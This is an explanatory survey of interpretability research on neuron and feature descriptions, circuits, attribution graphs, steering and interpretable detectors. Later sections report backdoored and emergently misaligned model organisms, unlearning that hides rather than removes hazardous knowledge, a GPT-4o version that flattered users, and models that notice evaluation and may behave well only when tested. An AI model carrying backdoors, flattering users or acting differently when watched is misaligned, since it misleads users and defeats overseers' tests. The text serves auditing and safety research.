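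Completeness helps detect backup components. If two neurons can each produce the whole output alone, a circuit that contains only one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, the worst result, because the other neuron still produces the output when the circuit is removed.

### From attention heads to attribution graphs

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues described an early circuit for a language model. The circuit explains how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification. They intervened on attention heads and labelled them by hand. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others keep the last position from attending to "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output. Labelling by hand was feasible because GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads.

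Later researchers wanted to build circuits from smaller parts than attention heads and MLP layers. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues built them from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which they selected with integrated gradients. They also introduced a test set on subject-verb agreement that other researchers have since reused.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it imitates a step of the calculation instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. It takes an MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output, using a few active features out of many. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads the input of one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

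predicted output of MLP ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W(k→ℓ) · f(k)

where f(k) contains the activations of the features that read layer k, and W(k→ℓ) is the matrix that turns them into a contribution to layer ℓ.

The imitation is never perfect, so researchers build a "local replacement model" for each prompt, as Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains. This model adds the difference between the real and predicted outputs back in as an error term. An attribution graph records how strongly the parts of this model affect one another. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of every active feature, error term and input token on every other feature and on the output logits.

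Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. An overview on Neuronpedia counts ten investigations, on behaviours that include multi-step reasoning and planning. In the investigation of the Dallas question, the graph contained features for Dallas, Texas and saying "Austin", which the researchers grouped by hand.

A weakness of these graphs is that their error terms have no descriptions. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* points out that these terms often carry a considerable share of the causal influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts. If "Austin" beats "Sacramento" by 5 logits and an error term supplies 2 of them, the graph can't explain those 2.

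The transcoder may also reach the right output by a different route from the model's. Suppose the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A cross-layer feature that fires on "Dallas" can write directly to late layers, so it could imitate both steps by itself. Training penalises active features, so it favours using this one feature over two, which leaves out Texas. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a toy model whose true circuit is known. It also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. Goodfire found that circuit tracing could discover interesting structure with little human guidance, but also saw hints that different replacement networks break a mechanism down differently.

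Interventions on the original model can partly guard against this. In the Dallas case, Texas appeared in the graph. If the model uses that step, suppressing a "Texas" group should make it name another state's capital.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit made of the model's own neurons needs no replacement network and has no error terms. Many researchers assumed that such circuits would be too large to be useful, which Arora and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B with the subject-verb agreement test set. Each item pairs a phrase with a plural subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars", with its singular counterpart, "The secretary near the cars". The model should continue the first with "have" and the second with "has". The metric is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

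The test set has four sentence patterns. For each pattern, the researchers computed attribution scores on 300 pairs of sentences and built circuits from the highest-scoring units. They then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They repeated this for circuits of different sizes and for several kinds of unit, including neurons, coordinates of the MLP's output, coordinates of the residual stream and SAE features. The same neuron at two token positions counted as two units.

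Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, which earlier studies had compared with SAE features. Arora and colleagues think this is because the activation function gives neurons, but not output coordinates, a special status. A neuron's output vector can be spread over all 4,096 coordinates of Llama's residual stream, so preserving one neuron's effect may take many coordinates. High-scoring neurons were also spread more evenly across the layers, while high-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two, which matters for tracing intermediate steps because these happen before the last layers.

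When the researchers computed the scores with integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits. When they switched to RelP, this difference disappeared. A circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete. A five-word sentence has nearly 2.3 million neuron activations in this model, so the circuit contained fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

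The main findings held when the researchers computed the scores from single sentences with a baseline of zero, rather than from matched pairs. Neurons still gave small circuits, and RelP still did better. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where they used only integrated gradients, neurons were again far better than output coordinates and competitive with SAE features.

The 200 neurons do not produce the right verb by themselves, because the test replaces only the other neurons' activations with averages and leaves the attention heads running. The averages also preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit only has to supply what distinguishes singular from plural.

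The number of connections was harder to reduce. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 connections between them, and removed the weakest connections. A connection's score was the share of the later neuron's activation that came directly from the earlier one, multiplied by the later neuron's attribution score. With the best method, a version of RelP that blocks indirect routes through other MLP layers, keeping about 100,000 connections gave a faithfulness of just over 80%. That is too many connections for a person to check, although they could read the descriptions of 200 neurons in an afternoon.

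Automatic descriptions were more useful for some neurons in these circuits than for others. Arora and colleagues read the descriptions and top examples for a circuit of 500 neurons on sentences like the one about the secretaries. They found that neurons in the middle layers tended to represent the number of the noun, and neurons in the late layers the number of the verb. One neuron that mattered on the noun, L17/N4140, fires positively on plural nouns in several languages. But its automatic description begins "words indicating qualities or categories", so a search for "plural" would miss its positive activations.

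### Tracing the Dallas question

Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model, 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their metric was the sum of the logits of the model's five most likely next tokens, and they kept every neuron whose attribution score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They removed 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit because they were always active.

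For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers read their descriptions, which came from Transluce's catalogue, and chose 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful. They sorted these by hand into six groups, which matched the groups in the graph for Claude:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | yes |
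| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | no |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | yes |

The neurons appear across the layers in the expected order, with the Dallas neurons first, the "say a capital" neurons much later and the "say Austin" neurons last. To steer a group, the researchers multiplied its activations by numbers between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named capitals, but of other states. This is good evidence that the model represents the state as a separate step. It is weaker evidence about the normal strength of each group, because multiplying by −4 pushes activations far outside their usual range and the researchers report only selected effects.

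The neuron L23/N8079− shows what each method contributes. Its automatic description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". This suggests that the neuron has something to do with capitals, but not that the Dallas answer depends on it. Its attribution score was above the 0.5% cut-off and the highest in the "say a capital" group, which marks it as important without identifying what it does. Its place in the circuit suggests that it pushes the model to name a capital rather than something else.

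Arora and colleagues tested this role on all 50 questions by multiplying the neuron's activation by numbers from 0 to 2. For most questions, this was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is stronger evidence than the group results, because the multipliers are much milder and zero is an ordinary ablation. It also shows that the alternative to the capital is the name of the state, which can't be inferred from the description.

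The methods gave conflicting results for the other neurons. The "say Austin" neuron whose description is about words ending in "un" could be found only by its attribution score. The "state" neurons had suitable descriptions and scores above the cut-off, but steering them never changed the top answer. Other parts of the model may compensate for them, or their effect on the probabilities may be too small to change the top answer.

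The metric also doesn't distinguish among the five most likely tokens. For the Dallas question, these include "Texas" and "Oklahoma" as well as "Austin", so a neuron that adds 1 to the logit of "Texas" gets the same score as one that adds 1 to the logit of "Austin".

The hand-made circuit leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, or 91%. The researchers chose the other 23 because they could understand them, so the circuit is only a readable outline of the calculation. It also does not explain why a head at the end of the prompt attends to "Dallas", because RelP freezes the attention weights.

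### When the description misses the arithmetic

Arora and colleagues found a clearer mismatch when they had the model add two numbers from 0 to 99. They traced all 10,000 sums and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. The automatic description of neuron L21/N10677− is about the word "and" before lists, but the neuron's average score was 2.40% on sums ending in 1 and 0.04% on other sums. When a sum ending in 1 is compared with one that doesn't, the neuron scores higher on the sum ending in 1 in 99.9% of cases.

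The description may still be accurate for ordinary text, where sums are rare. Another neuron, L28/N10436−, contributes mainly when the sum ends in 7, and its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about American presidents. A reader might notice that both years end in 7, but would probably conclude that the neuron is about history.

The researchers could see these roles in the attribution scores only because they had sorted the sums by their last digit. Without sorting them this way, they would have seen only that a neuron mattered for some sums and not for others.

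### Describing groups by what they do in the circuit

Reading hundreds of descriptions and grouping neurons by hand takes a long time. *ADAG* automates this part of the work. It also replaces the usual top-activating examples, which come from unrelated text, with information about the circuit itself. For each neuron in a traced circuit, Arora and colleagues compute an "attribution profile", which consists of two lists:

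input attribution to token i = x(i) · ∂a/∂x(i)

output contribution to logit j = a · ∂logit(j)/∂a

One list shows how much of the neuron's activation came from each input token, and the other shows how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. A neuron that promotes "Texas" and one that promotes "Austin" differ in the second list, even if their total scores are the same.

Neurons belong in the same group if both lists are similar. ADAG measures each similarity by the cosine, sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

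similarity = 2 · s_in · s_out / (s_in + s_out)

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.3, their combined similarity is 0.45, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6. If their outputs have opposite effects, the output similarity becomes zero, and so does the combined similarity. This keeps a neuron that promotes "Austin" apart from one that suppresses it, even if both respond to "Dallas". ADAG averages the similarities over the prompts in which both neurons appear, then divides the neurons into as many groups as the researcher chooses.

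With 64 groups for the 50 questions about capitals, practically no pair of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs with k-means. The groups were not very distinct, though. Their silhouette score was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that groups are compact and well separated.

Language models then write two descriptions of each group, one of the input tokens it depends on and one of the next tokens it affects. They write up to 20 candidates for each, and ADAG keeps the one that best helps a simulator predict the real profile. Another model condenses the two descriptions into a short label, such as "Dallas Texas".

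To compare the descriptions with human ones, an expert described eight hand-made groups from the same information. A simulator scored both sets by the correlation between predicted and real profiles:

| Descriptions of | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Effects on next tokens | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison favours the language model, because ADAG used a simulator to choose the model's best description from 20 candidates. The averages also hide large differences. For the "say Austin" group, the expert's description of the input scored 0.665 and the model's scored 0.437. Still, language models seem to do well at describing effects on next tokens, which ordinary descriptions usually leave out.

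ADAG's groups for the Dallas question passed some causal tests. Before any change, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating the group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Ablating "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating "not[southern capitals]", a group that suppresses southern capitals as answers, raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

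Of the 25 groups that the researchers ablated on this question, 22 had little effect, with "Austin" staying at 94% or more. Some of these 22 have labels unrelated to Dallas, such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids".

On another question, the groups helped to explain why the model favoured "Georgia" over the right answer, "Atlanta". Ablating a group called "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, with 43.6%. None of the other 19 groups ablated on this question had that effect.

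Judging by its label, ADAG's automatic "Dallas Texas" group combines the city and the state, which the hand-made groups keep separate, so ADAG's graph does not clearly distinguish the two steps of the reasoning. This may be because ADAG formed its 64 groups for all 50 questions at once, which leaves little room for a separate group for each city and each state.

Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to study a known weakness in the same model, which gives harmful medical advice when a request is worded in certain ways. They traced 150 variants of one request, which produced harmful answers between 0% and 88.5% of the time. One group of neurons contributed less on the variants that produced more harmful answers, with a correlation of −0.70. ADAG's label associates this group with redirecting users to safer advice. Switching the group off made harmful answers much more common, as did doubling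 the activations of another group.

Both changes also made the model's answers incoherent more often (21% and 13% of the time, compared with about 5% normally), so part of the effect may come from disrupting the model in general. Switching off another group stopped the harmful answers completely. Its label refers to urgent reminders about medication, but the researchers think it mainly helps the model follow instructions. Even a description based on a circuit can therefore reflect the topic of the prompts more than what the neurons do.

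### Grouping by description alone

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) traced attribution graphs in Gemma 2 2B using transcoder features. GPT-5 mini described each feature from five activating texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It used these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups. It then assigned the remaining features in batches of 50, merged groups with the same meaning and removed irrelevant ones.

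According to Patel and colleagues, annotating a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Their method costs 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 features and 61 cents for one of about 585.

One study compared its groups of features with human-made groups on 15 graphs that other researchers had already annotated. A language model wrote a description of each group, and another model used the description in two tests. In the first, it had to pick out a member of the group from ten feature descriptions. In the second, it had to pick which five of ten texts activate features in the group.

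| Groups | Found the right feature | Found the right texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance | 10% | 50% |

The automatic method's advantage on the first test is hard to interpret. GPT-5 mini grouped features with similar descriptions, and the test checks whether the descriptions in a group are similar. People may have grouped features by their role in the graph, which would not raise their score on this test. The incorrect options also came from features outside any group, and when the automatic method sorts all the features, these are mostly irrelevant and easy to reject. The test with texts depends less on the wording of the feature descriptions, and the automatic and human groups did about equally well on it.

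Patel and colleagues also tried 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a state as the intermediate step and half with a country. Their method found a group for the right state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that the method missed, and in the third it contained none. GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and the model's likely answers while grouping, so it could have inferred an intermediate step such as Texas from those. It was told to name groups using only the descriptions, but it may not have always done so.

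The steering results make that explanation less likely. Suppressing the intermediate group lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activations raised it, whether the model had originally been right or wrong. The groups therefore contained features that affected the answer, whatever the reason for their names.

The method ignores each feature's layer and position and how features influence one another, so it uses little of the information that distinguishes a circuit from a list of features. That seems to matter little for capitals, where each step has its own easily named subject. On arithmetic problems, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that other researchers had already found. This is consistent with the results for the last-digit neurons, whose descriptions were about lists and presidents.

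Cheap annotation makes it possible to search for circuits without choosing a behaviour in advance. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Gemma completing sentences from Wikipedia, which would cost roughly $30 to $60 at their rates. A language model rated the graphs and selected ten for people to read, and two of those were interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active, although the text had not mentioned water, and Gemma went on to write "of the Flathead River". This suggests that Gemma was already planning to name a river, but the researchers did not test this by steering.

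### The three methods side by side

The methods also differ in how often the computation must be repeated. Transluce described all of Llama's neurons once, and anyone can reuse the descriptions for any prompt. Attribution scores and circuits need new calculations for each behaviour. These don't take very long. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums in about six hours on four graphics processors, or roughly nine seconds of processor time per sum. Making sense of the results takes more effort than computing them.

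| | Descriptions | Attribution scores | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | When does this component fire, or what does it promote? | How much did this component contribute to this output? | Which components produced this behaviour together, and in what order? |
| Scope | One component, across many texts | All components, for a chosen output and baseline | Selected components and connections, for one prompt or a narrow task |
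| Cost | 4.6 cents per neuron in Transluce's catalogue, paid once | One backward pass per prompt with RelP, or one run per component with ablation | About nine seconds of processor time to trace a short sum; one to two hours to annotate a graph by hand, or 3 to 61 cents automatically |
| Test | Predict activations on new text; ablate the component to check claims about output | Compare with real ablations, including of several components at once | Measure faithfulness and completeness; steer each group |
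| Typical failure | Fits the strongest examples but misses the role in the task, as with the neuron for sums ending in 1 | Ranks a component highly without revealing its job, or misses one that has a backup | Explains a readable fraction of the calculation and leaves the rest unlabelled |

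## What are descriptions of components good for in practice?

Descriptions of neurons and features have to be judged against simpler tools. Someone who wants to find harmful text can search for keywords or train a classifier on labelled examples, and someone who wants a model to behave differently can reword the prompt or train the model further. For detection, descriptions tend to do worse than the alternatives when labelled examples are available, and better when they aren't.

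### Searching a catalogue

Descriptions make components searchable. Neuronpedia lets visitors search 50 million features and other vectors by the meaning of their descriptions, so a search for "physician" can find a feature described as "doctors". Visitors can also enter their own text to see what it activates, or steer a model with the features they find.

Transluce's observability interface helps users investigate a puzzling answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It describes the neurons that influenced the answer, using the catalogue of descriptions that Choi and colleagues made for that model. It then groups neurons with similar descriptions and lets the user steer a whole group at once.

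Suppose someone asks Llama for a weekend walk near Portland, Oregon, and it recommends a lighthouse in Maine, which has a Portland too. The investigation might go as follows:

1. The user selects the word "Maine" and gets the neurons that contributed most to it.
2. The neurons fall into groups, such as walking, lighthouses and the east coast.
3. The user turns down the east-coast group and asks again. If Llama now suggests a walk in Oregon, the group probably contributed to the mistake.
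4. The user turns down a random group of the same size, which should not fix the answer, and asks about Portland, Maine, to see whether the change has caused a new mistake.

The catalogue contains a neuron that might turn up here. Its highest activations include "east coast" in a text about beer, and its most negative include a trip to Portland in the Pacific Northwest, so setting it to zero would remove whatever it contributes about either coast. "East coast" would be too narrow a description, because the neuron also fires strongly on "eastern sierra", which is in California.

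Choi and colleagues warn that neurons with high attribution scores sometimes have activations below the range their descriptions cover. In the Portland example, a neuron labelled "lighthouses" might be only moderately active and might be doing something else at that level. The labels help users decide which neurons to steer first, but users still have to check the effect of steering them.

### Finding harmful text without labels

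A neuron that fires on a subject can be used to detect that subject, by flagging any text on which its activation exceeds a threshold. Shone and Dunlap tested this on open-weight models in the second of their November 2026 posts. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons using top-activating passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens readouts, which suggest what a neuron promotes, so the method needed no further training or labelled text.

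These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is roughly what one would expect. A keyword list for poisons misses a request that never names the poison and flags a gardener's question about poison ivy. A trained classifier can combine thousands of activations and weight them for the task.

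Neurons should therefore be most useful when a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has collected examples of it. Even then, someone needs a few labelled texts to choose a sensible threshold. A language model can also write training examples quickly, which may reduce the advantage of not needing them.

SAE features have similarly been compared with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues as part of the evidence that classifiers built on features do about as well as probes, but no better. In other comparisons, supervised methods have often beaten features.

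One possible reason is the SAE's reconstruction error, e. If d(i) are the feature directions and f(i) their activations, a probe with weights w computes, leaving out constant offsets,

w · x = Σ f(i) · (w · d(i)) + w · e

A classifier that reads only the features can reproduce the sum but not the last term, the SAE's error. If that error contains some of the information that separates harmful from harmless text, only the probe can use it. Features could sometimes do better, because an SAE computes them with a nonlinear function and a feature may match the target concept closely. But someone who has enough labels and only wants accurate detection has little reason to train an SAE first.

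### Steering with a neuron's output vector

Shone and Dunlap also used the output vectors of selected neurons to steer models. A common alternative steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on texts with and without the desired behaviour. The neurons' vectors worked about as well as trained methods, a better result than for detection. This may be because steering depends on what a neuron adds, and the J-lens readouts used to select the neurons describe exactly that.

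Even an accurate description of a feature may leave out the side effects of changing it. Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model talk about the bridge. In a later study, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic tried to reduce social biases by turning features up or down, which is called steering. Steering features related to gender bias also changed the model's age bias, which the features' descriptions gave no reason to expect.

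The effect of a vector can also depend on its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector to steer a model toward four different tasks, and changing only the vector's strength changed which task the model did. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model well toward one task, but adding them together steered it toward a third, unrelated task.

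The result shows that a network can respond to a direction in a way that no single description captures. This matters for tools that steer groups of neurons, since steering a group adds several vectors at once. However, he trained these vectors to behave this way, so the result doesn't show that the output vectors of ordinary neurons do the same. Steering can also have general side effects. In ADAG's medical-advice case, it made more of the answers incoherent.

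### Searching for hidden behaviours

Finetuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can give a model behaviours that ordinary tests miss. A model with a backdoor, for example, misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could ask thousands of questions without seeing anything wrong.

Shone and Dunlap looked for such behaviours by comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately given a known problem. Besides backdoors, the problems included emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely, and subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs seem unrelated to the trait.

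The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Some of the methods that worked start from the weights, so the auditor doesn't have to guess a trigger. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. This suggests that descriptions written for the original model can still be useful for the finetuned one, which would reduce the work of an audit. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

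Model organisms let researchers check the auditor's answer, but they may be easier to audit than real cases. The auditor can compare the finetuned model with the original, and the finetuning usually has one main purpose. If a problem developed gradually during the original training, the auditor would have no such clean comparison.

OpenAI researchers have used a similar approach with SAE features. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) explains that their earlier work on emergent misalignment began by selecting the features whose activations differed most between a model before and after problematic finetuning. This narrows the search, but a feature's activation can change a great deal without causing the behaviour, so further tests are needed to find the features that do.

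Auditors can also use descriptions of a model's whole state at a token instead of descriptions of its components. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their natural language autoencoders to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. The agents did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. For an auditor who wants to know what a model is representing at a given moment, this may be more direct than reading hundreds of neuron descriptions, but it doesn't show which neurons to change.

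### Text detectors that people can check

Some classifiers need to be explainable as well as accurate. Schools and conferences use detectors of AI-generated text to make decisions about people, who may want to know why a detector flagged their writing. The most accurate detectors are finetuned language models, which don't provide reasons, so Dugan and colleagues built detectors from SAE features that have descriptions.

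They took features from four layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they sorted documents into bands by the feature's highest activation in each document. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, read snippets of ten documents from different bands and wrote a description of at most 20 words. It then used the description to predict the bands of 50 documents. The description's score was the rank correlation between the predicted and real bands, and only features whose descriptions scored at least 0.7 went into the detector.

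The detector itself is a weighted sum of the features' highest activations h(i) in a document, turned into a probability:

p(AI-generated) = σ(b + Σ β(i) · h(i))

Training penalises the weights β(i), so many become zero. You can explain a decision by listing the features that contributed most, with their descriptions. Suppose an essay has an activation of 4 on "restates the main point in the last sentence", with a weight of 0.6, and an activation of 2 on "personal anecdotes", with a weight of −0.8. If b is 0, the total is 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 69%. If the student can show that the assignment required a closing restatement, a teacher can leave out that feature and recalculate, which gives a total of −1.6 and a probability of 17%.

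Dugan and colleagues trained the detectors on a collection of English texts by people and 41 language models. The table shows results on text from the same collection and on two unfamiliar sets, COLING and RAID. The last two columns give the share of AI-generated texts that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written texts.

| Detector | AUC, familiar text | AUC, COLING test | Caught, COLING test | Caught, RAID |
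|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic features, such as punctuation and parts of speech | 0.819 | 0.777 | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| Finetuned Gemma | 0.998 | 0.856 | 53.2% | 74.9% |
| Described features of finetuned Gemma | 0.992 | 0.824 | 49.1% | 64.5% |
| Described features of ordinary Gemma | 0.952 | 0.882 | 61.3% | 78.6% |
| The same, with SAEs adapted to this kind of text | 0.969 | 0.953 | 89.2% | 84.4% |

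The features of finetuned Gemma nearly matched its accuracy on familiar text, but they also did poorly where finetuned Gemma did. Features of ordinary Gemma were less accurate on familiar text but more accurate on unfamiliar text. This difference may come more from ordinary Gemma's activations than from the SAEs or the descriptions. A linear probe on the same activations would help separate these explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

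Using only well-described features sometimes made the detector miss considerably more AI-generated texts. On the COLING test, the share it caught fell from 81.8% to 61.3% with ordinary SAEs, but stayed at about 89% with the adapted SAEs.

Described features made little difference to accuracy for academic peer reviews. Dugan and colleagues' detectors for this task all had an AUC of 1.00, including the one that used only linguistic features. That detector was already open to inspection, so the SAE wasn't needed to make an inspectable detector as accurate as the others.

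Even the best detector in the table would wrongly flag many human essays. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-generated, it would catch about 89 of them at the COLING rate but also flag 45 of the 900 human essays, so about a third of the flagged essays would be human-written. A list of reasons gives the people who wrote them something to dispute, although it shows only why the detector flagged an essay, not who wrote it.

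Researchers can also use described features to find out what to look for in a collection of texts. Dugan and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Movva and colleagues, who found that a feature for being surprised or shocked predicted engagement with news, and one for food safety problems predicted lower restaurant ratings. The second result is unsurprising, but the method doesn't require researchers to list candidate explanations in advance.

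### Unfamiliar inputs

Dugan and colleagues scored their descriptions on the collection of documents they used for training. A feature whose description fits those documents might respond to something else in an unusual essay, and the detector would then output a wrong reason for its decision.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this problem for Goodfire's claim that neurons are easy to interpret. Elhage and colleagues had justified mechanistic interpretability partly by the hope of anticipating problems in models before anyone observes them. For that purpose, a description has to hold in situations that nobody has seen yet. The post therefore asks which texts Goodfire used, and suggests a simple test for any explanation of a model's behaviour: whether it is more informative than just reading the prompt.

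It also lists kinds of text on which descriptions might fail:

- patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- random words and phrases
- "glitch tokens" and other strings that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

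The post gives a reason to test descriptions on such texts, but it reports no experiments, so it isn't evidence that the descriptions fail there. There is evidence that descriptions fail on less exotic material. For example, the Llama neuron whose description is about the word "and" before lists contributed to sums ending in 1. A tester who used only ordinary prose would probably have missed this.

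The alternatives fail in similar ways. Finetuned Gemma was almost perfect on familiar text but caught only about half of the AI-generated texts in the COLING test. A keyword list fails when people use a new word. One advantage of a description is that it predicts when a unit will fire, and anyone can check that prediction on a new kind of text without retraining the model. If the prediction fails, the user at least knows not to rely on the description for that kind of text.

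### The wider case against interpretability

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers several arguments for doubting that interpretability research is worth the effort. One is that the best models will inevitably be too complex to explain. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on understanding those. This is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that short descriptions of single components are the right kind of explanation.

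Another objection is that interpretability hasn't improved AI systems. Potts gives counterexamples, including a 2013 study in which Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find the best image classifier of its time. He also counts less formal analysis of how networks learn as interpretability, such as the research that led to better ways of representing word order. By that broad definition, interpretability has clearly been useful, though most of his examples didn't depend on descriptions of neurons or features.

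Potts finds the objection about safety the hardest to answer. He writes that interpretability "has not really come close" to making AI safer, and that most gains so far came from testing behaviour, adjusting training and careful software design. His example is a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. OpenAI detected the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's later training and its system prompt. As far as the public knows, OpenAI did not use an analysis of the model's circuits or activations to do any of this.

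If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. For instance, a model that can tell it is being tested could behave well only during the test.

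Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since reported using natural language autoencoders to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. They found cases where the model believed that someone was evaluating it but did not say so, and supported these findings with independent methods. Reading the model's answers alone would not have revealed this, so the audit partly provides the success story that Potts was missing. However, it relied on descriptions of whole activations, and doesn't show that descriptions of individual neurons or features would have found the same thing.
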